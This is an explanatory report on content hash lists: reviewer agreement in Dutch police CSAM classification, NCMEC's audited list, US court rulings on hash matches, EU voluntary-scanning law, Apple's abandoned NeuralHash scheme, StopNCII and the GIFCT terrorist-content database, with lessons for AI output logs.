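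The May 2025 experiment used real case material from the Dutch National Police. One police reviewer had already classified 2,031 images and videos. Two more reviewers, whose daily work is to classify such material, then sorted the same items into CSAM, animal pornography or "other". They couldn't see anyone else's votes on the first 1,000 items, but for the remaining 1,031 they could open a tab that showed the earlier votes. The two reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the first group and 97.1% of the second.

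Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since two people who put most items in the same category will often agree. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.670 in the blind phase and 0.893 when the reviewers could see earlier votes. The blind reviewers agreed on 89.4% of items, but their kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68%. Their result was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is less impressive than 89.4% suggests.

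The results do not establish that seeing earlier votes makes reviewers more accurate. The researchers warn that reviewers may "follow the leader", particularly when tired or unsure. One of the two reviewers agreed with the other slightly more often when voting last than when voting second (98.0% against 96.2%), and a reviewer admitted looking at colleagues' answers in doubtful cases.

Copying could produce the higher figure. In 1,000 items, the blind reviewers would disagree on 106. Suppose that the first reviewer is right on half of these, and that the second, on seeing the first vote, switches to match it on 77. Agreement rises to 97.1%, but about 38 of the switches are from a right answer to a wrong one, and both reviewers are then wrong on those items. Blind review would have shown the disagreements, and a holder could have sent the items to somebody else.

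The two phases also used different items, so the second set may have been easier. Neither percentage measures accuracy directly, because the study had no independent record of which pictures were illegal. It treated an item as settled when all three votes agreed, but reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake.

In the phase with visible votes, where the researchers could compare all three reviewers, at least one disagreed on 8.4% of the files. That is a large share to leave unexamined if a conviction may depend on the answer. For hashes that platforms use to block uploads, the researchers think two reviews are usually enough if reviewers can pass uncertain items to a third person. They recommend three blind reviews for criminal investigations.

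When the two police reviewers later discussed 49 disputed items, they most often mentioned recognising a series. Dutch case law allows police to treat a whole set of pictures as CSAM if at least one of them shows explicit abuse. A reviewer who recognises the set will classify a neutral-looking picture from it as illegal, while a colleague who doesn't will choose "other". This works in an investigation, where police can see the whole set, but less well in a hash list, because a platform that matches the picture sees it alone and may not understand why it is listed.

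The reviewers also found it hard to judge age and to decide whether a pose was sexual. When in doubt, they tended to choose "other", which keeps lawful pictures off the list but misses some illegal ones. One said, "I reviewed 120,000 images yesterday", and thought it unavoidable that some had slipped through.

### The audit of NCMEC's list

One outside company has checked NCMEC's entire list. NCMEC hired Concentrix, which moderates content for large firms, after a competitive selection in 2023. In its letter to NCMEC, Concentrix (2024) called the work the first audit of any CSAM hash list.

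Nine moderators examined all 538,922 unique images and videos behind the list. Each file received two separate reviews, which checked NCMEC's assessment that it met the federal definition of child pornography. Concentrix upheld 99.99% of the entries and found 59 exceptions. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in the other two the moderators couldn't tell whether they were looking at a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

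This is about one exception in 9,100 files, which is good evidence that the list contains very few obvious mistakes, such as a holiday photograph or a picture of an adult. It is weaker evidence about borderline entries, because the moderators knew that NCMEC's analysts had already judged every file illegal, much as some of the Dutch reviewers could see earlier votes. An auditor could test whether this influenced the moderators by mixing in lawful pictures and counting how many they confirmed as illegal.

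The moderators also worked fast, completing almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks. They spent between 40% and 65% of their working time looking at material, so if they worked 40-hour weeks, they had roughly four to six seconds for each review. Sixty percent of the files were videos.

NCMEC paid for the audit, hosted it at its site in Rochester, New York, and trained the moderators to use its software. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* quotes the site director as saying that NCMEC did not intervene in the decisions. Some of these arrangements are hard to avoid, since an auditor can't lawfully take the files away, but a regulator or court could still choose and pay the auditor.

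The audit covers the list as it stood in late 2023. Its figure can't be compared directly with the 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC shared at the end of 2025, because one file can have several hashes. Companies therefore cannot tell from the two figures how much of the current list outsiders have examined.

### US courts and matched files

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a private party has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. In cases about hash matches, judges have had to decide whether NCMEC counts as part of the government, and whether an officer who opens a matched file learns more than the company did.

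In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least an agent of the government, because federal law gives it duties and powers that private citizens lack. For example, companies must send it illegal pictures, and its staff may lawfully receive and examine them. In Ackerman's case, AOL had matched one of four pictures attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and looked at all four. The court found that opening the email went beyond AOL's search, since the other attachments might have shown something private and lawful. The same court later upheld Ackerman's conviction because investigators had acted in good faith.

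Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a police officer who opens only the matched file needs a warrant. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), PhotoDNA had flagged files that a man uploaded to Microsoft's cloud storage, and a detective opened them without a warrant. The appeals court in New Orleans allowed this, reasoning that the detective already knew from the match what the files were and merely confirmed it by looking at them.

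The appeals court in San Francisco took the opposite view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's own matching software had flagged four email attachments, but no Google employee had looked at them before an investigator did. Google's report gave only a general category for the pictures, and the investigator learned exactly what they showed by looking at them. The court added that Google had not searched Wilson's email when an employee looked at the same picture earlier in another person's account. The court threw out the conviction.

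In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the appeals court in New York agreed that police needed a warrant to open a file that Google had matched but not viewed. It still upheld the conviction because the officers had reasonably believed their search was lawful. At the time, the Supreme Court had not settled the disagreement.

Police can avoid the problem by getting a warrant before they open the file. A company can also have an employee look at each match before reporting it, though this exposes more people to the pictures. Where courts follow *Reddick*, an officer may open a matched file without a warrant because the list and the software are considered reliable. If the list entry is wrong or the match is false, the officer will be looking at a stranger's lawful private pictures.

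These cases also help explain why US law requires companies to report the CSAM they find but does not require them to search for it. If Congress ordered companies to scan, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf without warrants.

### EU rules on voluntary scanning

In the European Union, the main dispute concerns private messages. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Since December 2020 it has covered web-based messaging and email services as well as telephone companies, so providers lost their legal basis for scanning messages. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, CyberTipline reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect in 2021. The drop shows how many reports came from this kind of scanning, but not how many led to an arrest or the rescue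 of a child.

The exemption expired on 3 April 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against the Commission's proposal to extend it (*Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved a new exemption on 23 July 2026. The exemption lets companies detect, report and remove CSAM and evidence of grooming until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Parliament had insisted on that exclusion, and its press release, *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), quotes wording that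 also covers messages to which encryption "has been or will be applied". A company therefore can't rely on the exemption to scan a message on the user's phone just before the app encrypts it.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules and are due to meet next on 8 December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions using a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known pictures, new pictures and grooming. The Parliament wants searches only for known material and only among specific users, with prior approval. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, a judge would give this approval, and the Council appears to be considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

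Even the Parliament's narrow position accepts lists of known pictures. Detecting new pictures and grooming is more controversial because software has to guess what a picture or conversation means, with no verified entry for comparison. The Parliament's demand for named targets would still make a list much less useful, since its main advantage is that a company can easily check every upload.

The permanent law would also create an EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse, which would process companies' reports and maintain a database of indicators for detecting abuse, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. Courts and parliaments could supervise a public body more easily than a charity, but governments could also press it to add other kinds of material.

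### Why people accepted these lists, and what AI companies' logs lack

CSAM is illegal almost everywhere. Interpol's Baseline definition covers only abuse material showing real children who appear to be under 13. According to the IWF, such material is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Holders in different countries can therefore share entries with little argument over whose law applies. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to share such a picture, so a match is strong evidence of a crime whatever the context. Most AI output, by contrast, is lawful. A match in an output log shows where a text or picture came from, but whether anyone did something wrong depends on how they used it.

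US law also names one organisation, NCMEC, to receive reports, so companies know where to send them. NCMEC is allowed to hold pictures that would be illegal for anyone else to keep. No comparable organisation collects AI output.

People examine pictures before NCMEC or the IWF adds them to a list, but an AI company's log would have to record everything automatically. NCMEC's staff had labelled 77.1 million files by the end of 2025, after decades of work. ChatGPT received that many visits in little more than a day, according to the 2023 estimate that Krishna and colleagues used.

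The lists also contain little information about the people who use a platform. A hash list describes pictures that analysts have judged illegal, and it holds nothing about a user whose uploads never match. An output log records what every user asked for, including the great majority who did nothing wrong. This is probably the most important difference, because the holder cannot remove it through careful management.

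AI-generated abuse pictures are difficult for the existing system to handle. NCMEC received more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and more than 182,000 of them involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. Its staff can add these pictures to a list after reviewing them, which helps to stop copies, but an offender can generate a new picture each time. Rottier and colleagues also warn that hotlines may receive more synthetic material than they can handle.

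The AI company that generated a new picture may be the only one with a record linking it to an account. Reports from AI companies have often had too little detail for police to use. In 2025, more than half of those from Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI and X.AI lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC says that Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

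## Apple's abandoned photo-matching scheme and StopNCII

Most companies that use the CSAM lists check pictures against them on their own servers, so their computers have access to every photo a customer uploads. Two projects from 2021 were designed to limit what the organisation running them could learn. Apple planned to find known abuse pictures in its customers' online photo libraries without learning anything about their other photos. StopNCII, a British service for adults whose intimate pictures others might share, collects hashes of the pictures but never receives the pictures themselves. Apple dropped its plan, but StopNCII is still running.

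### How Apple's matching would have worked

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). It covered only photos that a customer chose to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. Apple (2021) described the steps in its *Security Threat Model Review*:

1. Child-protection organisations compute hashes of abuse pictures with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. Apple cannot do this itself because it doesn't have the pictures.
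2. Apple keeps only hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, have submitted.
3. Apple encrypts these hashes with a secret key, which is called blinding, and puts the blinded list into the operating system of every iPhone. Nobody can read the hashes from the phone.
4. When a customer uploads a photo, the phone computes its hash, combines it with the blinded list and produces an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains a small copy of the photo. Nothing on the phone shows whether the photo matched.
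5. If an account has more than a set number of matches, at first 30, Apple's servers can decrypt the vouchers of the matching photos. They cannot decrypt the others.
6. A second hash function checks the small copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

The cryptography behind this is called private set intersection, which lets two parties find out which items their sets have in common without showing each other the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's version, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but nobody has a practical way to work out the number from the result.

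Apple chooses a secret number α and publishes L = αG, where G is a fixed point. It turns each listed hash x into a point H(x) and stores P = αH(x) in the blinded list. For a photo with hash y, the phone looks up the entry P in the place where y would be if it were on the list. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and calculates:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from S and sends Apple the voucher and Q, but not S. Apple multiplies Q by its secret number and gets αQ = βαH(y) + γαG. If the photo is on the list, then P = αH(y), so αQ equals S and Apple can make the key. Otherwise, αQ differs from S and the voucher stays locked.

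A second layer of encryption inside the voucher enforces the minimum number of matches. Each matching voucher contains one piece of the key to this layer, and Apple needs more than 30 pieces to rebuild the key. Below that number, Apple could still see which vouchers' outer layers it had decrypted, so the phone also sends some fake matches to hide the true count.

This method only detects identical codes. Apple therefore couldn't count codes within 30 bits of each other as a match, as users of PDQ can, and depended on NeuralHash giving altered copies exactly the same code.

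### Why Apple wanted 30 matches

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million photos. Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but it is about 33-fold. It set the match threshold, the number of matches needed before it could decrypt anything, so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives this as a chance per year.

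If a customer has 100,000 lawful photos, each with a one in a million chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least k false matches is roughly 0.1ᵏ ÷ k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging this customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 12 million |
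| 10 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

A threshold of ten matches would be more than enough for this customer. The full calculation shows that a threshold of 30 keeps the risk below one in a trillion even for someone with 5 million photos. This fits Apple's statement that it had assumed libraries larger than any that existed.

False matches are independent if one makes the next no more likely, which isn't the case in real photo libraries. Someone who holds down the shutter button may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a dog, and NeuralHash is supposed to give such pictures the same hash. If that hash happens to be on the list, all 40 match. Each would count towards the threshold, because Bhowmick and colleagues' design gives every photo its own identifier even when the hashes are equal. The burst therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a million times higher than Apple's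 figure. If 100 million customers each had one such burst, about 100 of them would be flagged.

Some kinds of picture may also produce more errors than others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested NeuralHash on photographs of human faces. In theory, it should take about 2⁴⁸ pictures (281 trillion) to find two with the same 96-bit code. They found several such pairs after hashing only 2¹⁶ faces (about 65,000). The pairs were within their own collection, not matches with an abuse list, so they don't give a rate of false accusations. But they suggest that errors would fall more heavily on people who take many portraits. They also found that NeuralHash often gave different codes to pictures that should have shared one.

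A match threshold also protects people against errors in the list itself. If reviewers had listed a lawful picture by mistake, a customer who had it would have got one match, and nobody at Apple would have seen anything. But Apple would also have learned nothing about a customer with 25 real abuse pictures, whereas platforms that use PhotoDNA can report a single picture.

### The two-jurisdiction rule and Apple's audit plan

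Apple assumed that a lawful picture might get onto an organisation's list by mistake or because somebody forced the organisation to add it. The two-jurisdiction rule was its main technical defence. If a government made its national hotline add a protest poster to its list, Apple would discard the hash because no foreign organisation had submitted it.

The rule offers no protection against two governments that cooperate. Apple claimed only that customers need not trust any group of organisations under the same government. The rule also assumes that the organisations judge pictures independently. But they already share hashes, and if one organisation passed on another's entries as its own, a single mistaken decision could satisfy the rule. Apple couldn't detect this without seeing the pictures.

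Apple also planned to put the same list on every phone, so that nobody could give one customer a different version. It would publish a root hash, a short code that changes if any part of the list changes, and customers could compare it with the code on their own phones. Outside auditors could visit Apple and confirm that the list contained only entries that the organisations had submitted in common.

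### Objections and Apple's replies

Critics mainly feared that governments would demand the addition of other kinds of images. The security blog Educated Guesswork noted that the system treats the entries as "just images", and that nothing in the mathematics restricts them to child abuse. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM FAQ addresses misconceptions and concerns about photo scanning* (2021) discusses the example of "Tank Man", the photograph of a protester in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Silicon Republic, called the scheme a backdoor, however narrow and well documented.

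Apple replied that it would refuse such demands, as it had refused earlier demands to weaken its customers' privacy. It added that its reviewers would check whether a picture actually showed child abuse. A government that slipped a political picture into the list would therefore also have to force Apple to tell its reviewers to report it. This makes secret misuse harder, but it is less reassuring where a government can openly pass a law, because Apple would then have to obey or leave the country. Apple's staff would also have seen the customer's private pictures before deciding not to report them.

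Customers couldn't inspect the list either. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to moderate encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) explain that a secret list makes it hard for users to verify that a company is looking only for what it says it is. Apple's root hash and audits would have shown where the entries came from, but an auditor without access to the pictures couldn't have confirmed what was in them.

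Within two weeks of the announcement, somebody published what they said was the NeuralHash code, and within hours someone else had produced two clearly different images with the same hash. Apple told Motherboard that the code was a generic version, not the final one, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, thought an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with rubbish images.

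An attacker can make as many colliding images as needed, so the one in a trillion figure doesn't apply here. But the attacker would have to get more than 30 of them into the victim's iCloud library, defeat a second hash function that Apple kept secret, and convince a human reviewer. The attack would be more likely to waste reviewers' time than to get an innocent person reported. Levy and Robinson (2022) reached a similar conclusion about false matches in general in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Both worked for British intelligence and supported further work on scanning users' devices.

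Apple postponed the scheme in early September 2021 and later abandoned it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel attribute the withdrawal to strong criticism over privacy and security. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance. Apple had tried to answer a similar objection about surveillance in 2021. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say its current purpose is undisclosed.

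### Proving what a secret list contains

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic protocols that would let the public check some claims about a list without seeing it, using three kinds of proof. Kulshrestha and Mayer had published their own design for private matching in 2021, and they too were reluctant to see such systems put into use.

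Outside groups can certify that they approve the list. Customers could then check that, for example, a children's charity and a civil liberties group had both endorsed the list on their phones. The certificate is only as reliable as the groups' review, and few groups can legally look at the pictures. An audit like the one Concentrix carried out for NCMEC would help, because the auditors look at the pictures and the certificate then links their approval to the list that phones actually use.

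The holder can also prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, as Apple could have done for the Tank Man photograph. These proofs cover only pictures that someone thinks to ask about, so the list could still contain a leaked document that the public has never seen and a government might want to find.

The third protocol eventually notifies users whose lawful pictures produced false matches. These notices would give outsiders some evidence of how often the system fails, but the company would already have seen the pictures.

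Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. Scheffler and Mayer do not think systems that disclose users' encrypted content are trustworthy enough to deploy. Levy and Robinson are more optimistic. They propose that child-protection organisations agree on one consistent list that they can vouch for publicly and auditors can check privately, and they expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones. The two sides disagree largely about institutions, since proof that several organisations approved a list does little to reassure someone who distrusts all of them.

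### StopNCII

The people who add entries to StopNCII's database don't want anyone to see their pictures. Someone who fears that a former partner will post an intimate photograph selects it on the service's website. Software on the person's device computes a hash of the photograph and sends only the hash. The person gets a case number and a PIN, and participating platforms receive the hash to compare with what their users post.

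SWGfL, a British charity, created StopNCII with Meta in 2021 and runs it through its Revenge Porn Helpline. Meta still provides money and technical help, according to StopNCII's *Supporters* page. SWGfL lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Bing, Pornhub and OnlyFans among the partners. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reported that Google would also use StopNCII's hashes. Bluesky joined in November 2025, when the service was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That figure counts the images people have submitted, so it doesn't show how many platforms have removed.

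StopNCII's *FAQ* says users must appear in the picture, have a copy of it, and have been at least 18 when it was taken. The service also accepts sexual deepfakes of the user. It doesn't ask for a name, and it keeps IP addresses for up to 30 days without linking them to cases. It uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photos but MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos, so trimming one second from a video is enough to avoid a match. The service doesn't cover encrypted messaging.

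Keeping the picture on the device protects victims from curious staff and from theft of a photo archive. The hashes still carry some risk, because every participating platform receives them and Athalye's work on PhotoDNA showed that someone can rebuild a blurred likeness from a hash.

It also means that SWGfL cannot check what people submit, so somebody could enter a rival's advertisement or a news photograph without the service noticing. The safeguard comes later, when a platform finds a match and checks whether the picture breaks its own rules. One answer in the *FAQ* says that platforms remove matching images, but others say that platforms review them first. *How StopNCII.org Works* says that platforms remove a picture only if it violates their policy on intimate image abuse.

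A moderator can easily reject the advertisement, but a false claim about a picture that really is intimate is much harder to recognise. For example, a hostile stranger might submit a picture that an adult performer posted willingly. The moderator can see what the picture shows, but not who submitted the hash or whether the performer agreed to its publication. StopNCII says it cannot remove hashes on request, and only the person with the case number and PIN can withdraw a case, so the performer has to appeal to each platform.

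### Which methods would work for an AI output log

Private lookups are the most promising. A newspaper checking a leaked picture may not want an AI company to know that it has the picture. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes a way for a device to check whether an item is in Google's collection while keeping both the item and the rest of the collection private. The newspaper could compute the picture's fingerprint on its own computer, as StopNCII's users do, and then search the company's log this way. But the method matches only identical fingerprints, so it would miss many edited pictures and nearly all paraphrased text. The encrypted search that Singhi and colleagues designed can find approximate matches, but it is slower.

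Private lookups protect the person who searches but not the chatbot users whose conversations are in the log. Apple's design doesn't hide the list from Apple, and an AI company would likewise know the contents of its own log because its system wrote the entries.

A match threshold would help a platform that wants to know whether an account posts mostly AI text. If a log search wrongly flags 1% of human texts and the platform checks ten human-written posts by one person, the chance of at least one false flag is almost 10%, but the chance of five or more is about 1 in 40 million if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because one person's posts tend to share a style and subject, so the real chance of five or more would be higher. A threshold wouldn't help a teacher who has only one essay. Splitting the essay into ten passages wouldn't solve this, because a student who quotes the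 same well-known source throughout could trigger several false matches.

The two-jurisdiction rule could govern who opens a log, but not what goes into it, because only the company running a system sees its output. If a company in California and a regulator in Europe held the key shares in Singhi and colleagues' design, neither government could open the log by pressuring one organisation.

Outside groups couldn't certify billions of private conversations either, but proving that an item is absent from a list could be useful. If someone accused an AI company of generating a forged letter, the company could prove to a court that the letter was not in its log without revealing the log's other contents. It would have to publish a root hash of the log regularly, before any dispute, so that it couldn't delete the entry afterwards. The proof would cover only the exact text of the letter, and the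 court would still need evidence that the company had logged everything its system wrote.

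## The GIFCT database of terrorist content

Platforms that use the child-abuse lists or StopNCII mostly search for pictures that other people have entered, but platforms are the main contributors to the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). If YouTube removes a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Discord, which has different rules about what people may post, can then look for the same video among its own users' posts.

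GIFCT, an American nonprofit organisation, is the holder. Technology companies founded it, pay for most of its work and sit on its board.

### How rival companies came to share a list

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of the most extreme terrorist images and videos they removed. Supporters of ISIS were posting the same material on one platform after another. The four companies founded GIFCT in 2017 under pressure from the US and European governments, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024).

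GIFCT started as a consortium of companies, and Facebook, now Meta, managed the database. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The companies created a separate label in the database for his footage. They also turned GIFCT into an independent nonprofit, which began work in 2020 with its own director and staff.

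Meta continued to manage the database until 2022, when GIFCT took over and asked every company with access to sign a new agreement. According to GIFCT's transparency report (2022), 14 companies had access in July 2021, five of which had never joined the organisation. Those five lost access. Governments have never been able to search the database.

WIRED reported in 2024 that the database was on Meta's servers. Meta may therefore be able to see what its competitors look up, depending on how the system handles searches.

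### How members add and use entries

An entry passes through several companies' hands:

1. A member finds an image, video or document on its platform and decides that it meets GIFCT's inclusion criteria, which GIFCT calls its taxonomy.
2. The member computes a hash of the file, labels it and adds it to the database. The labels describe, for example, whether the file shows violence or tries to recruit people.
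3. Other members search the database for matches with content on their own platforms.
4. A member that finds a match decides under its own rules whether to remove the content.
5. If that member thinks the entry or its labels are wrong, it can record its disagreement, which all the other members can see.

GIFCT can also create entries itself. In 2022 it added hashes of documents that attackers had published to explain their violence. Academics helped it collect the documents. The database holds both cryptographic and perceptual hashes.

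GIFCT keeps no copies of the content, so it can't settle a dispute by looking at the file. It says the member that added an entry decides whether to remove it. Other members can ignore a hash they think is wrong, but it may stay in the database for everyone else.

An entry therefore records one company's judgment, and each later match calls for a new one. GIFCT's diagram of the process shows a person reviewing the match before the platform acts. But GIFCT states on its database page that it does not dictate how members use hashes or moderate content, so the review depends on the member. GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal. A user who wins an appeal on one platform may still lose the same post on another, because the entry that caused the match remains in the database.

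After a new attack, GIFCT's board must formally activate what it now calls a Perpetrator Content Incident before members can add hashes of the attacker's recordings under the incident's own label. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* lists 14 activations of its wider incident procedures in 2025, across seven countries. Only two, for stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow, allowed members to add hashes of the attackers' footage. In the other 12, GIFCT helped members share information about the attack.

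### Hashes and distinct items

GIFCT publishes the number of hashes in the database and the number of distinct items. A distinct item is a group of files that look the same or nearly the same to a person.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| of which images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
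| of which videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Members of GIFCT | 22 | 33 | 39 |

All of these except the membership figures are approximate. The database also holds about 200 distinct texts.

One video can have many hashes because people crop it, compress it or add a logo, and because members use several hashing programs. The database averages about six hashes per distinct item, but the number varies widely. Members have entered 119,764 hashes connected with a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, and only three connected with an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023. The Udaipur and Christchurch attacks account for more than two thirds of all hashes with an incident label.

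Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, while the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000, so most of the new hashes were probably further versions of material already in the database. New items may also have replaced some that members deleted. The hash count can also fall sharply without any attack disappearing from the database. GIFCT's percentages for 2022 imply about 216,000 hashes for the Udaipur killing, nearly 100,000 more than at the end of 2025.

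The number of hashes indicates how well the database can catch altered copies, but the number of distinct items is a better guide to how much material the members have judged to be terrorist content.

### Who may join, and who decides

A company that wants to join GIFCT must have public rules against terrorism, let users report content and appeal, publish regular transparency reports, and publicly commit to respecting human rights. It must also show interest in new technical tools and in supporting civil society groups that oppose extremism. GIFCT helps applicants meet these conditions and then asks its board to confirm their membership.

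TikTok applied to join GIFCT in 2023. According to WIRED's investigation, the application failed because two of the four board members abstained. The board members at the time were Meta, Microsoft, X and YouTube (GIFCT, 2024). TikTok competes with most of those companies for viewers and advertising, so executives of its rivals were deciding whether it could use a safety tool. The refusal meant that TikTok could not search the database or add what its own moderators found.

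TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, along with Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, GitHub, Snap and the social platform 4D Hype. Members don't have to use the database. GIFCT names 23 members that have connected to it or are doing so, and neither TikTok nor Anthropic is among them. The total of 39 members counts some platforms owned by the same company separately, such as Facebook and Instagram.

X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal safety work. In August 2024, The Sunday Times had already reported that members thought X's place on the board damaged GIFCT's credibility because of content from Hamas on the platform, according to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*.

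GIFCT changed its rules in the summer of 2024 to let its members elect up to two companies to the board each year. Discord and Twitch won the seats for 2026. Founding companies Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold the other three seats permanently, so they still have a majority. GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Meta as chair for 2026.

The founders also supply much of the money. The board provides GIFCT's operating budget, although all members have had to pay dues since 2025. GIFCT spent $3.24 million that year, including only $215,588 on the database and incident response combined. The database costs so little because the members' own staff do most of the reviewing.

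An advisory committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society comments on GIFCT's work. The Australian government is one of its vice-chairs, and the German and Dutch governments have recently joined. They can influence the organisation's priorities, but they have no vote on the board and no access to the hashes.

### The music video and the missing originals

In 2022, one member told another that two hashes in the database matched a harmless music video. WIRED identified it as a video by the singer Rick Astley. The company that had added the hashes reviewed them and agreed that the video did not belong in the database. In its account, GIFCT doesn't mention whether any platform had removed the video because of the match.

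The same company then reviewed other entries. It kept the hashes it found to be correct and, as a precaution, deleted those for which it no longer had a record of the original file. GIFCT separately asked several members to check random samples of their own entries. The members reported no significant errors, but found a very small number of wrong labels and an even smaller number of entries that did not meet the criteria.

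The database shrank from 2.3 million to 2.1 million hashes over this period. Members had described only a few mistakes, so most of the 200,000 lost hashes were probably ones that nobody could check any longer. Companies delete content they have removed once its retention period ends, partly to comply with privacy law, but GIFCT normally keeps the hash. Contributors may therefore be unable to produce the files behind an unknown share of the database.

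The sampling exercise was also much weaker than the outside audit of NCMEC's list. Each company checked its own work, and GIFCT did not publish the sample sizes or an error rate. At the speed of NCMEC's auditors, nine moderators could view 408,000 items once in about three weeks. Terrorist content would take longer, because a reviewer may need to know the language, the group and the event. An auditor would also have to visit each company to see the files, some of which no longer exist.

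Members provide some independent checking by commenting on one another's entries. In 2022, about 34,000 hashes, or 1.63% of the database, had a response from at least one company besides the contributor. The responding companies supported 94% of these hashes and disputed the other 6%, or about 2,000.

GIFCT also expressed the disputed hashes as 0.097% of the whole database. Using that figure as an error rate is misleading, because it assumes that the 98% of hashes with no outside response are correct. Applying the 6% to the whole database would be just as wrong, since members may be more likely to comment on entries that look doubtful. GIFCT warns against extending the results to the rest of the database. By the end of 2025, still only about 2% of hashes had feedback, so nobody outside the companies can give a reliable error rate.

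### What counts as terrorist content

Reviewers can usually identify child-abuse pictures from the picture itself, but to identify terrorist content they often need to know who made it, who is posting it and why. In *Understanding hash list sizes*, Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own terrorism hashes, gives this dependence on context as a reason for careful verification.

Governments don't agree on which groups are terrorists, and the companies at first avoided deciding for themselves. They accepted only images and videos from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list, which gave them a baseline they could all support, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains.

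The disadvantage was that the UN list concentrates on al-Qaeda, ISIS and groups linked to them, so equally violent white supremacist propaganda could fall outside the criteria. In its 2021 taxonomy report, GIFCT acknowledged that many of the people it had consulted thought this narrow scope reflected bias in the counter-terrorism field, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material.

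GIFCT has widened the criteria in stages:

| Period | What members could add |
|---|---|
| At first | Images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list |
| From 2019 | Footage that attackers recorded or streamed, after GIFCT activated its incident procedure |
| After the 2021 review | Attackers' manifestos, certain web addresses that lead to terrorist content, and branded publications of extremist groups |

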